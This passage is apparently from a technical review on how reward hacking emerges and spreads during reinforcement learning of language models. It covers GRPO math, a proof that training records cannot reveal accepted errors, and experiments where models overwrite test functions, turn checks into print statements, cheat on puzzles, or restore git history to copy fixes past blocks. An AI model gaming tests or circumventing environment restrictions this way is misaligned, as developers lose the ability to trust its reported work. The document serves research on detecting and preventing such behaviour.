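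### Why one success can matter

A single success gets a lot of weight in GRPO if the other rollouts for the same prompt fail. With pass-or-fail rewards and one pass among $G$ rollouts, the mean reward is $1/G$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{G-1}/G$. The passing rollout's advantage is therefore

$$\frac{1 - 1/G}{\sqrt{G-1}/G} = \sqrt{G-1},$$

which gives the earlier figure of 3.9 for $G = 16$ and rises to 7.9 for $G = 64$.

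If $k$ of the $G$ rollouts pass, each passing rollout gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$. In a group of 16, an exploit that passes alongside 14 honest solutions gets 0.26, a fifteenth of what it would get as the only success. So an exploit gets the largest advantage on prompts that the policy can't otherwise solve.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the update from the whole group. They prove that it equals

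$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\big(\bar s_{\text{pass}} - \bar s_{\text{fail}}\big),$$

where $\bar s_{\text{pass}}$ is the average direction of parameter change that makes the passing rollouts more likely, and $\bar s_{\text{fail}}$ is the same for the failing ones. The multiplier is 0.24 for one pass in 16 and 0.5 for eight passes in 16. One lucky exploit can therefore produce almost half as strong an update as an even split, if the directions differ by a similar amount.

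The multiplier is zero when all rollouts in a group pass or all fail. If each rollout passes with probability $p$, this happens with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$ in a group of $G$ rollouts. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to the success rates of Llama-3.1-8B on 215,608 mathematics problems. With groups of 16, about 32% of groups would give no signal. The model had failed all 64 recorded attempts on 4% of the problems.

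On such a problem, an exploit may be the only response that ever earns a reward. *DAPO* (2025) describes a widely used variant of GRPO that discards groups in which every rollout passes or every rollout fails, and samples more prompts to replace them. This filter keeps a group with 15 failures and one exploit.

### How fast a small probability grows

The calculation below uses a made-up policy to illustrate how long an exploit takes to become common after discovery. It does not model a real run.

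The policy has two options. It uses the exploit with probability $p$ and earns 1, or makes an honest attempt and earns 0. Its only parameter is the log odds $\theta = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so $\frac{dp}{d\theta} = p(1-p)$. Expected reward is simply $p$, and its gradient is therefore $p(1-p)$. Consider three update rules in continuous time:

$$\dot\theta = p(1-p) \quad \text{(plain policy gradient)},$$

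$$\dot\theta = \sqrt{p(1-p)} \quad \text{(divided by the reward's standard deviation)},$$

$$\dot\theta = 1 \quad \text{(natural gradient)}.$$

The natural gradient divides the ordinary gradient by the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the policy's outputs respond to a change in the parameter. Here the Fisher information is also $p(1-p)$.

Since $\dot p = p(1-p)\,\dot\theta$, the time to go from a starting rate $p_0$ to 50% is

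$$T = \int_{p_0}^{1/2} \frac{dp}{p(1-p)\,\dot\theta}.$$

For the three rules this gives

$$T_{\text{natural}} = \log\frac{1-p_0}{p_0} \approx \log\frac{1}{p_0},$$

$$T_{\text{std}} = \frac{2(1-2p_0)}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}} \approx \frac{2}{\sqrt{p_0}},$$

$$T_{\text{plain}} = \frac{1}{p_0} - \frac{1}{1-p_0} + 2\log\frac{1-p_0}{p_0} \approx \frac{1}{p_0}.$$

Making the exploit 100 times rarer adds about 4.6 units of time under the natural gradient. It multiplies the time by about 10 when the rule divides by the standard deviation, and by about 100 under the plain policy gradient.

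GRPO divides by the standard deviation, but the $2/\sqrt{p_0}$ result assumes very large groups. With $p = 0.001$ and groups of 16, about 98% of groups contain no exploit and provide no learning signal. Early amplification is slow because it depends on finding the exploit repeatedly. A group of size $G$ contains exactly one exploit with probability of about $Gp$, and such a group moves the log odds by $\sqrt{G-1}/G$. The average movement per group is therefore about $p\sqrt{G-1}$, or $3.9p$ for groups of 16, so the time again scales as $1/p_0$.

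Some GRPO variants don't divide by the standard deviation, which brings back the plain policy gradient. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) shows that the average update is then $(G-1)/G$ times the true gradient, so the group size $G$ hardly matters.

The table gives times in units of one over the learning rate. The column for groups of 16 comes from averaging Bay and Yearick's formula over the possible numbers of passes.

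| | Natural gradient | Divided by std, very large groups | Divided by std, groups of 16 | Plain policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 50% | 4.6 | 20 | 33 | 108 |
| From 0.1% to 50% | 6.9 | 63 | 270 | 1,013 |
| From 0.001% to 50% | 11.5 | 632 | 26,000 | 100,000 |
| From 10% to 90% | 4.4 | 10.7 | 11.5 | 26.6 |

In the column for very large groups, if the exploit rate starts at 0.1% and one unit is five training steps, the rate stays below 10% for about 290 steps and then rises from 10% to 90% in about 53. The same smooth equation governs the whole run. The growth looks sudden because the update is proportional to a quantity that starts near zero and peaks when the exploit rate is 50%. With groups of 16, the exploit rate is below 10% for about 96% of the time it takes to reach 90%.

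Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) reports the same pattern in a language model. Prime Intellect, a company that builds tools for reinforcement learning, gave a 1-billion-parameter model a hidden reward for using an arbitrary word. In every run where the exploit took over, the within-group variance of the hidden reward peaked within two steps of takeoff, when between 34% and 58% of responses contained the word. This is about where a quantity of the form $p(1-p)$ should peak.

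Real policies have many more options than the two-option example, and a better option can become less likely at first. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) gives an example with three options that earn 1, 0.9 and 0.1. A policy that starts with only 1% probability on the best option moves toward a worse one, and plain policy gradient needs over 7,000 iterations to escape. An exploit that scores only slightly better than honest work could stay rare for a long time for the same reason.

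A language model also uses the same parameters for every prompt, so success with an exploit on one prompt can make the model more likely to use it on others. Deng and colleagues built this spread into a simulator of training, which estimates how strongly hacking on each prompt increases hacking on other prompts. Rollouts from the three prompts with the strongest estimated effect contained hard-coded outputs or other shortcuts.

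Finally, a prompt's influence on each update depends on the other prompts in the batch. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) points out that the Adam optimizer rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so prompts whose rewards barely vary still contribute little compared with the others. An exploit should therefore spread more easily when the intended task provides little signal. Prime Intellect lists this as one of three conditions for an exploit to take over, along with a nonzero baseline rate and hidden rewards that vary within a batch. In its experiments, the exploit spread faster when the policy had already mastered the visible task or couldn't do it at all.

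### Competition with correct answers

The two-option example leaves out honest responses that pass. These earn the same reward as the exploit, so it isn't obvious why training should favor the exploit over them. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyzes this case.

Responses fall into three groups: correct, hacked and rejected, with total probabilities $p_C$, $p_H$ and $p_N$. A hacked response is a wrong one that the verifier accepts, whether it is an honest mistake or a deliberate trick. The acceptance rate is $a = p_C + p_H$, which is also the expected reward, and the *hacked share* is $q = p_H/a$.

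Their theory assumes that the verifier and the mix of prompts stay fixed, and that the verifier never rejects a correct response. It also replaces training steps with *gradient flow*, in which the parameters move continuously along the exact gradient $g$ of the acceptance rate $a$. The acceptance rate then never falls, because $\dot a = \|g\|^2 \ge 0$.

To see whether hacks gain on correct responses, Moya and colleagues track the log odds $z = \log(p_H/p_C)$. Let $s_C$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the gradients of the log probabilities of the three groups. Each points in the direction of parameter change that makes its group more likely. The log odds change at the rate $\dot z = (s_H - s_C)\cdot g$. Because the three probabilities add up to one, the reward gradient is

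$$g = a(1-a)\big[(1-q)\,s_C + q\,s_H - s_N\big],$$

and substituting it gives

$$\dot z = a(1-a)\Big[\underbrace{(s_H - s_C)\cdot(s_C - s_N)}_{\text{correctness-to-hack leakage}} + \underbrace{q\,\|s_H - s_C\|^2}_{\text{hack bias}}\Big].$$

*Hack bias* reflects the hacks' own contribution to the reward gradient. It is never negative, and it grows with the hacked share if the other quantities stay the same.

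*Correctness-to-hack leakage* is positive when the change that favors correct responses over rejected ones also favors hacks over correct responses. For example, suppose rejected programs ignore the sample inputs in the prompt, correct programs use them properly, and hacked programs hard-code them. Training the policy to pay more attention to the samples would move it from rejected programs toward correct ones, and might then move it further toward hard-coding. Leakage can also be negative, in which case the same change favors correct responses over hacks.

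The hacked share grows exactly when the sum in the brackets is positive. A larger hacked share strengthens hack bias, which favors further growth. This feedback loop isn't guaranteed to continue, because the gradients change as the policy does.

The equation doesn't imply that a rare exploit always wins. If each of the three groups is a single option with its own logit, it reduces to

$$\dot z = (1-a)(p_H - p_C),$$

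so hacks gain on correct responses only if they already outnumber them. With 50% correct responses and 1% hacks, the hacks lose ground. A rare exploit needs some other advantage, such as prompts on which nothing else passes, or a trick that carries over easily from one prompt to the next.

Both advantages may have helped the exploit in the runs of Deng and colleagues. In one of their environments, the prompt showed some of the tests. Among responses that passed only these tests, ordinary wrong programs were fairly common at first and clear hard-coding was much rarer, but hard-coding eventually dominated. This is consistent with shared parameters spreading the exploit, because hard-coding works on many problems while the errors in wrong programs vary. The researchers also found that the exploit began earlier when problems were ordered from easy to hard than in many other orders. They suggest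 that honest solutions become rare on the later, harder problems and so compete less with the exploit.

### When reward rises and correctness falls

A growing hacked share doesn't necessarily reduce correctness. Since $p_C = a(1-q)$,

$$\dot p_C = (1-q)\,\dot a - a\,\dot q.$$

The $(1-q)\,\dot a$ term is the gain in correctness from rising acceptance, and $a\,\dot q$ is the loss as accepted responses shift toward hacks. Correctness falls when the loss is larger. For example, if acceptance rises from 60% to 80% while the hacked share rises from 10% to 20%, correctness still improves from 54% to 64%. If the hacked share rises to 40% instead, correctness falls to 48%. Under gradient flow, reward is still rising whenever correctness is falling, so the decline doesn't show in the reward curve.

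Moya and colleagues checked the theory on a small artificial problem with eight prompts, where they could compute every probability exactly. The verifier accepted two-thirds of responses at the start. In their main setting, leakage began at −1 and hack bias at $4q$, so the hacked share should initially grow only if it exceeds 25%. They tried three starting values:

- With a hacked share of 10%, reward and correctness both improved.
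- With 30%, correctness rose at first and then fell.
- With 50%, correctness fell throughout. The formulas give an initial loss of 0.037 per unit of time and an initial gain of 0.031.

They then kept the starting acceptance and the 30% hacked share fixed and changed only the features of the rejected responses, which alters the leakage. With leakage of +1, correctness rose briefly and then began to fall. With leakage of −3, it improved along with reward throughout the plotted range. Two runs can therefore start with the same reward and the same number of hacks but end very differently, which may partly explain why initial exploit rates predicted onset poorly in *SimHack*.

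They also trained a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two were right, so copying the hint earned full reward. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

This is good evidence that amplification can almost eliminate correct answers even when they earn the same reward as hacks. It doesn't show how a model discovers a hack, because 30% of the demonstrations used to prepare the model were hacks. Gradient flow also leaves out discovery. It follows the exact gradient, so an exploit with a probability of 0.00001 influences training from the start, whereas in a real run the exploit has no influence until the policy samples it.

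### Why the training record can't reveal accepted errors

Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor can be guaranteed to detect reward hacks from the training record alone, even if the record includes every prompt, response, reward, gradient and policy parameter.

The proof compares the same run under two definitions of correctness. Under one, every response that the verifier accepts is correct, while under the other, some accepted responses are wrong. The verifier gives the same rewards in both cases, so with the same random choices the policy samples the same responses and receives the same updates, and the two records are identical. A monitor that uses only the record must therefore raise the alarm in both cases or in neither, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

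Knowing that hacks exist doesn't help identify them. Swapping the labels of all the correct and hacked responses again leaves the record unchanged, so for any accepted response, a monitor's guess must be wrong at least half the time under one of the two labelings. For the same reason, no correction based only on the record is guaranteed to reduce hacks without reducing correct responses. If an update does this under one labeling, it reduces correct responses without reducing hacks under the other.

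This limit also applies to a KL penalty. If the policy's average KL divergence from a reference policy is $K$ nats, the probability of a hack can differ from its reference value by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$. This bound guarantees a change of no more than 10 percentage points only if $K$ is at most 0.02 nats, and above 2 nats it exceeds 1 and provides no constraint. The penalty also limits only how far the policy moves, regardless of whether it moves toward hacks.

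The result applies only to guarantees that must hold for every possible definition of correctness, including absurd ones. Someone who reads a rollout and knows that overwriting the tests isn't a solution has information about the task that the proof excludes. But the result does mean that nobody can certify a run from its reward curve, or from more logs of the same verifier's decisions. The limit would remain if the verifier rejected some correct responses, but the equations would be more complicated, because correctness could then also fall when those rejected responses became rarer.

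The missing information can come from *audits*, which check whether an accepted response is correct. Moya and colleagues use audits to estimate the direction that makes hacks more likely, and push the policy the opposite way. They first remove any part of this push that would change the acceptance rate, so the rest moves probability from hacks to correct responses. If audits cover all the hacks and the correction stays strong enough, the hacked share decays exponentially from its initial value to a level that depends on how strongly the verifier's rewards favor hacks.

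In the digit task, this correction raised correctness on test prompts to 97.2% when every accepted response was audited, and to 95.2% when each had a one-in-four chance of being audited. But hacks were common in that task, and a rare exploit takes longer to catch in an audit, just as it takes longer to discover. With 256 rollouts per step and an exploit rate of 0.001, the policy first samples the exploit after about 4 steps on average. Auditing a quarter of accepted responses would first catch it after about 16 steps, if its rate hadn't risen in the meantime.

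## Experiments on when an exploit takes over

The two-option calculation predicts that an exploit stays rare for most of a run and then spreads quickly. The calculation doesn't give the number of steps, which depends on the model, the task and the learning rate. Several teams have measured how long the takeover takes by planting an exploit, or deliberately leaving one open, and counting the rollouts that use it.

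### A hidden reward for one word

Prime Intellect published the simplest version in May 2026. It trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a 1-billion-parameter model from Meta, for 100 steps with a batch size of 128. The reward for each response was

$$(1-w)\cdot\text{visible} + w\cdot\text{hidden}.$$

The visible part measures how well the response meets the prompt's stated requirements. The hidden part is 1 if the response contains a chosen word and 0 otherwise, and the model is never told about it.

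To test how much the baseline rate matters, Prime Intellect asked for a story about an ancient forest, with no other requirements, and rewarded a different word in each run. Of the six words, "whisper" already appeared in 84% of stories before training. The table shows how long each of the other five took to appear in half of the stories, alongside predictions from the three update rules in the two-option example.

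| Word | Baseline rate | Observed steps to 50% | Natural gradient | Divided by std, very large groups | Plain policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 | 27 | 47 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 24 | 51 | 147 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 | 26 | 62 | 218 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) | 29 | 88 | 431 |

The formulas give times in arbitrary units. Each prediction column uses the "forgotten" run to convert those units into steps, so only the other four rows test the predictions.

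None of the rules fits every row. The natural gradient is right about "midnight" but predicts that "Tuesday" will reach half of the stories by step 29, more than 70 steps too early. The plain policy gradient is far too slow for all four words. Dividing by the standard deviation comes closest overall, but is about 50% too slow for "midnight", 40% too slow for "copper" and somewhat too fast for "Tuesday". Under that rule, the time is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the baseline rate, so a word that is 50 times rarer should take about 7 or 8 times as long. The observed times for "forgotten" and "Tuesday" differed by a factor of a little over 9.

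Prime Intellect instead concludes from the table that above a baseline of about 1%, each doubling of the rate saves 3 to 5 steps, and that below 1% the relationship flattens because an early search phase takes up most of the time. The data only weakly support this. Above 1%, only two words are informative, since "whisper" started past the 50% mark. Below 1%, "ocean" and "copper" do take similar times, but going from "copper" to "Tuesday" halves the baseline and more than doubles the time. Waiting for the first sample also explains little of the delay. With 128 rollouts per step and a 0.16% chance of "Tuesday" in each, the first one should appear after 5 or 6 steps on average.

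The low baseline rates are probably imprecise, too. All six percentages match whole counts out of 640 responses. If that was the sample size, "Tuesday" appeared once, "copper" twice and "ocean" three times. One occurrence in 640 is compatible with a true rate between about 0.004% and 0.9%. A true rate of 0.12% would bring the standard-deviation rule's prediction for "Tuesday" to about 100 steps. The table also has only one result per word, so it doesn't show how much the timing varies by chance.

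The words differ in how easily they fit the story as well as in frequency. "Copper" fits easily into a forest story, as in a copper key or copper-colored leaves, and rewarding it changed the rest of the vocabulary very little. Rewarding "Tuesday" changed the frequency of nine other tracked words by more than 5 percentage points, including a 20-point rise for "iron", because the model began to write a different kind of story. Some of the delay may therefore come from how much else in the stories had to change.

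Prime Intellect concludes that no exploit is too rare for reinforcement learning to amplify. Its experiment shows amplification from baseline rates of around 0.2%, but it didn't test rates near the 0.001% in the earlier calculation. At that rate, a 100-step run would probably end before the policy sampled the exploit.

### The shape of the takeover and the difficulty of the task

Prime Intellect ran its other experiments with stricter prompts. One asked for a short text on the benefits of exercise, in exactly five sentences, all in lowercase and without commas. The hidden word was "silver". In runs where the exploit took over, the share of responses containing "silver" went through three phases:

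- It stayed near zero, and the hidden reward gave almost no learning signal.
- It rose from near zero to about half over roughly 20 steps.
- It stayed above half, and the learning signal disappeared again as nearly every response came to contain the word.

If an engineer measured the exploit rate every 25 steps, the entire rise could fall between two measurements.

The hidden reward stayed the same in the next comparison, but Prime Intellect varied how it scored the visible task.

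| Visible reward | Course of the visible reward | Steps until half the responses contain "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Must pass every check | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest check counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Passing any one check is enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all checks | rises from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven checks | rises from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

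The exploit took over fastest when the visible task was too hard to earn any reward, and fairly fast when every response earned full marks. This is expected if an exploit spreads more easily when the intended task gives little learning signal. Gaps as small as 47 versus 51 steps could easily be chance. The twofold difference between the fastest and slowest runs is more convincing because this mechanism predicts it.

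This mechanism can make a countermeasure backfire. Prime Intellect added a rule against any word containing the letter "v", which "silver" breaks. The policy hacked more readily, apparently because the rule also made the visible task harder to improve at. In another test, a system prompt told the model not to write about metals or metallic colors. Takeover came earlier, at step 41 instead of 64, and at step 53 instead of 66 on a 3-billion-parameter model. Prime Intellect suggests that mentioning metals makes "silver" more likely even when the instruction is negative, but it didn't test this explanation. A prompt that allowed the model to optimize for any scoring pattern sped up takeover on the smaller model, but on the larger one no takeover occurred within 100 steps, so the effects of prompts here are hard to generalize.

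### Overwritten tests

Many coding exploits replace good work, unlike an arbitrary word, which can appear alongside it. One widely used environment contains 992 medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a site with programming exercises. The prompt names the function that will evaluate the solution, `run_tests()`, but doesn't show its code. If a response defines its own `run_tests()`, that version replaces the real one. Code that compiles earns a reward of 0.5, and passing either the real tests or the model's own earns another 3.

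Before training, Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, used this loophole or tried to in 0.09% of its responses. The GRPO runs on these problems lasted 200 steps, each with 16 rollouts for each of 16 prompts, so at that rate the first attempt should come after about 4 steps. In each of the runs without countermeasures, the exploit took over after about 80 to 100 steps, so nearly all of the delay must be the time training took to amplify the exploit after it first appeared. By the end, about 79% of the model's responses to new problems were wrong solutions that passed only its own tests, and another 14% were correct solutions that overwrote the tests anyway. With the loophole closed, the same training produced practically no hacking.

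The correct solutions that overwrite the tests give the exploit a second way to spread. They earn full reward because they are correct, but training reinforces everything in the response, including the overwriting. In one variant of the experiment, researchers discarded every rollout whose solution passed only its own tests, so that no successful hack could influence an update. Hacking still rose slowly to 0.9%, while correct solutions that overwrote the tests became more common. This looks like the correctness-to-hack leakage that Moya and colleagues describe, in which reinforcing correct responses also makes hacks more likely.

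A penalty can also be too small to stop the takeover. Suppose a detector catches 90% of hacks and withholds the 3 points for passing. A hack then earns $0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8$ on average, while an honest solution that fails earns 0.5. Hacking therefore remains the better option on problems that the policy can't solve. In most runs with imperfect detectors, hacking either stayed close to zero or rose to between 40% and 60%.

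The figure of 80 to 100 steps is specific to the training settings. Deng and colleagues used the same loophole in most of their 325 runs. When they cut the learning rate from 0.00007 to 0.00003, the exploit apparently never reached half of the rollouts in any of ten Qwen3-4B runs, judging by the onset times, which did not vary at all. The wording of the prompt also matters. In a single run with a prompt that explained the test function in more detail, the final hacking rate was only about 21%.

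### Cheating examples in earlier training

A model can also pick up an exploit before reinforcement learning starts. Khalifa and colleagues found such a case while preparing their number-puzzle experiment. They had OpenAI's o4-mini write about 16,000 example solutions and kept those that passed the test for fine-tuning. When o4-mini couldn't find a solution, it sometimes cheated, for example by rewriting the test, and these examples passed too. As a result, roughly 190 of the 15,600 fine-tuning examples contained cheating.

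Reinforcement learning then made five passes over at most 4,000 new puzzles in batches of 32, which is no more than 625 steps. By the end, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96% of puzzles when it always chose the most likely next token, and on 85% with ordinary random sampling. When Khalifa and colleagues repeated both stages without the cheating examples, the exploit rate stayed near zero throughout, and the model ended up solving about 78% of the puzzles. This is the best evidence so far that the baseline rate can determine whether an exploit takes over within a run, because both experiments used the same model, puzzles and reward.

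Of the two models that learned to cheat without fine-tuning on examples, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct ended at about 60%. It changed the target number to one it could reach and left the test alone. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen examples of cheating, almost always overwrote the test. The examples seem to have taught it a particular exploit as well as a general willingness to cheat.

Fine-tuning on cheating examples did not always make the exploit take over. Llama-3.1-8B's cheating rate stayed near zero, and those of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. To test whether a higher proportion of cheating examples would change this, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% cheated. Llama-3.2-3B now reached about 80% with every set, and higher proportions only made the exploit take over sooner. Qwen2.5-3B leveled off at about 19%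 with the 5% set and at roughly 45% to 52% with the other two. The 5% set contained only 100 cheating examples, fewer than the original set, yet it made Llama-3.2-3B cheat far more. The proportion of cheating examples therefore seems to matter more than their number.

The gold reward, which measures true quality, stopped improving when use of the exploit rose sharply in the two models that learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, and it fell in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which had seen the cheating examples. A flat gold curve might therefore mean either that the policy has learned all it can or that cheating has replaced further learning.

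Step counts aren't directly comparable across these experiments because the learning rates differed. The rate was 0.000003 in the puzzle runs, 0.00007 in the main LeetCode runs and 0.0001 in Prime Intellect's runs, so a step in Prime Intellect's runs was nominally about 33 times larger than one in the puzzle runs. Even within a single setup, different exploits can start at very different times, as Wang and colleagues found with different biases planted in a judge model.

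### Exploits that stalled or came back

*Investigating reward hacking*, by the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, describes a failed attempt to get planted exploits to take over. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own faulty verifier. Some exploits were as simple as adding a certain comment to the code. Every problem description contained hints from which a model could in principle work out the exploit.

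EleutherAI trained Qwen3 models, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and tried many variations of the training setup. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless prompted to look for exploits. In the run EleutherAI plotted, the gap between the faulty verifiers' reward and a secure verifier's grew about a fifth as fast as the reward itself. This gap overstates the hacking, because many of the responses behind it were honest attempts with bugs that the faulty verifiers missed.

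Qwen3-4B learned to overwrite LeetCode tests within about 100 steps, but larger Qwen3 models barely learned these exploits. EleutherAI suspects this is because Qwen models don't generalize hacking from one coding problem to another. To investigate, it fine-tuned models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B both found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS-20B still exploited about 25% of problems and Qwen3-32B fewer than 5%. So the two models were about equally able to find new exploits, but GPT-OSS-20B was much more likely to use them unprompted.

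The number of exploits probably matters too. Overwriting `run_tests()` works on all 992 LeetCode problems, so every success makes the policy more likely to use it on the rest. If EleutherAI's 26 exploits were spread evenly, each would work on only about 29 problems, and learning one would help little on problems that need a different one. In all the fast takeovers described so far, a single exploit earned the reward on every prompt. Nobody has tested this explanation by varying only the number of exploits.

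An exploit can also decline before it takes over. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, let Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rewrite the test function for LeetCode problems. In 200-step runs with five random seeds, both models followed the same course. At first they often rewrote the tests but got little reward for it, because the new tests included checks that their own solutions failed. After about 10 steps they mostly switched to solving the problems honestly. From about step 25 they went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with print statements that can't fail. By the end, Phi-4-mini hacked 99.9% of test problems and Llama 78.9%.

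An engineer who fitted a curve to the number of rewritten tests between steps 10 and 20 would have concluded that the problem was going away. Counting every rewrite groups the early and late attempts together, but only the late ones were effective exploits. Counting successful hacks separately would avoid the false trend but still give little warning that the rewriting would return.

Wu and Tang also tested what causes models to return to hacking. With easier problems, Phi-4-mini never returned to hacking, but Llama, which is weaker at coding, still did. They then capped the number of correct rollouts that could contribute to each update, at values from 50 down to 10. Hacking returned sooner in both models as the cap was lowered. This is good causal evidence that exploits take over sooner when reward from honest solutions is scarce, and it agrees with Prime Intellect's result for tasks that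 are too hard. Wu and Tang also suggest that models learn what a passing output looks like during the honest phase, and that this leads them to the better exploit, but neither experiment tests that.

### Jumps with model size

Before these experiments, the best-known evidence for sudden failure came from comparing models of different sizes. Pan and colleagues varied the number of parameters in their policies by factors of 100 to 10,000 and found phase transitions for four of their nine proxies. For a fifth proxy, true reward fell as policies grew, but without an abrupt drop.

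One of the phase transitions occurred in a simulation of the pandemic response in Austin, Texas. Each day the policy could tighten, loosen or keep the social distancing rules, which had five levels. The true reward included public health, the economy and political cost, while the proxy left out political cost. Larger policies tightened the rules earlier than smaller ones, which kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. That scored well on the proxy, but it meant imposing strict rules when few people were visibly ill, which has a high political cost.

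Each point in such a comparison is the final result of a separate run, so a jump between sizes is weak evidence of how any one run progressed. The larger pandemic policies may have shifted gradually toward early restrictions during training, and the plot against size would still show a jump if the smaller networks could not learn that strategy. An exploit can also take over quickly without any change in model size, as it did in the LeetCode runs.

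In the Atari game Riverraid, Pan and colleagues used a proxy reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement. Larger policies did not get lower true reward. But when they varied the length of training with what seems to be the same proxy, true reward at first rose along with the proxy reward and then declined.

The two kinds of jump undermine different methods of predicting a failure. If behavior changes suddenly with size, a trial run with a small model can mislead engineers about a larger one, even if they measure true quality throughout. The early part of a run can also be a poor guide to the rest if behavior changes suddenly during training. A developer who scales up a model and trains it for longer faces both problems. Policy size doesn't always matter, though, and it barely moved the gold-reward peak in the runs of Gao and colleagues.

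### Do more capable models hack more?

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Rogero (2026) reviews it in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of the dangers of advanced AI. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that more capable models generally hacked more, except among OpenAI's GPT models. *ImpossibleBench*, a 2025 benchmark that models can pass only by cheating, found a similar pattern, except among Anthropic's Claude models. The evaluator METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested on the same software tasks.

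*SpecBench* (2026) measures how much worse an agent's code does on hidden tests than on the tests the agent could see. Almost every model did well on the visible tests. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had smaller gaps, though even the strongest models had some gap. A weak programmer can write brittle code that fails hidden tests without trying to game anything, so the gap partly reflects skill. That may explain why the trend is the opposite of the one in benchmarks that count deliberate cheating.

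*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares models of several sizes on safety questions about images, and size seems to help there too. Larger models hacked less, particularly under the better of two reward designs, but the hacking rate was still 11.9% at 32 billion parameters. Khalifa and colleagues saw roughly the opposite pattern in their puzzles. After fine-tuning on the original set of examples, the models that cheated most had 7 or 8 billion parameters, while some smaller ones stayed below 20%.

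One reason for the disagreement may be that greater capability has two opposing effects. A more capable model can earn more reward honestly, which leaves less to gain from cheating, but it can also find and carry out exploits that a weaker model can't. Which effect is stronger should then depend on how hard the task is for that model. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* supports this. It tested five models from major developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and for most of the models and environments, the hacking rate rose steadily as the task got harder. Wu and Tang's runs with Phi-4-mini also fit, since the model hacked almost every hard problem but stayed honest when the problems were easier.

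Training also seems to matter, independently of model size. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from the same base model using large-scale reinforcement learning. R1-Zero hacked substantially more often on the same tasks. The comparison is better controlled than one between models from different companies, but it involves only one pair, and R1-Zero's training also made it better at reasoning. Like the other benchmark results, it comes from finished models, so it can't show when in training the hacking began.

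If hacking depends on a problem's difficulty relative to the model's ability, results at a fixed difficulty could give false reassurance. Developers generally use harder training problems as their models improve, because problems that every rollout solves provide no training signal under GRPO. A stronger model may therefore hack less than its predecessor on the old problems but just as much on the new ones.

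## Long runs scored by tests and answer checkers

Developers of coding agents often learn of an exploit in a large training run only after the policy has started to use it. Their reports are therefore less informative about exact timing than the planted-exploit experiments, but they cover stronger models, longer runs and exploits that nobody designed.

### Agents that look up the fix

Many training tasks for coding agents come from software projects hosted on GitHub. The agent gets a project as it stood before its developers fixed a certain bug, and a set of tests checks whether the agent's own fix works. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, has the same format. Projects keep their full history in a system called git, and if the agent's copy includes history from after the bug was fixed, the agent can read the developers' fix.

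Xiaomi found this leak in the official SWE-bench environments. An appendix to its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes training Qwen3-32B with the leak still open. Xiaomi tracked hacking by counting phrases in the agent's trajectories that are typical of a search through later history. The count measures attempts, whether or not they succeed, and covers only the listed phrases, so a policy that switched to another way of reaching the fix would seem to have stopped hacking. Xiaomi closed the leak in its own training environments and found no hacking in its released model.

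The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a model with 80 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active at a time. Before training, the team removed each project's connection to its online original, along with the branches and tags that could lead to later versions. But in the later stages of reinforcement learning, the agent began to restore the connection or download a fresh copy of the project. Cutting off the network would have prevented this, but agents need it to install packages and read documentation. The team instead blocked any command that combined a repository link with a network access tool, and told the agent what was prohibited. The team then read through trajectories and found that the rule had effectively eliminated the hacking.

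The report plots scores on SWE-bench Verified, a curated subset of the benchmark, against training steps, with and without the blocking rule. Without the rule, a copied fix counts as a solved problem, so a rising score is better evidence of skill in the run with the rule.

In the run with the rule, the average number of turns (each an action by the agent and the response to it) also rose from 50 to 130. The Qwen team interprets this as a new ability to work on long tasks. A policy might also take more turns because it is searching for leaks or because longer trajectories happen to score well, and the average doesn't show which explanation is right. *T1* (2026), which trained an agent to work in a computer terminal, uses a rough test that treats growth as harmless if it levels off. In its main run, the number of turns leveled off after step 60, while in a version with an additive length penalty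 it kept rising past 50.

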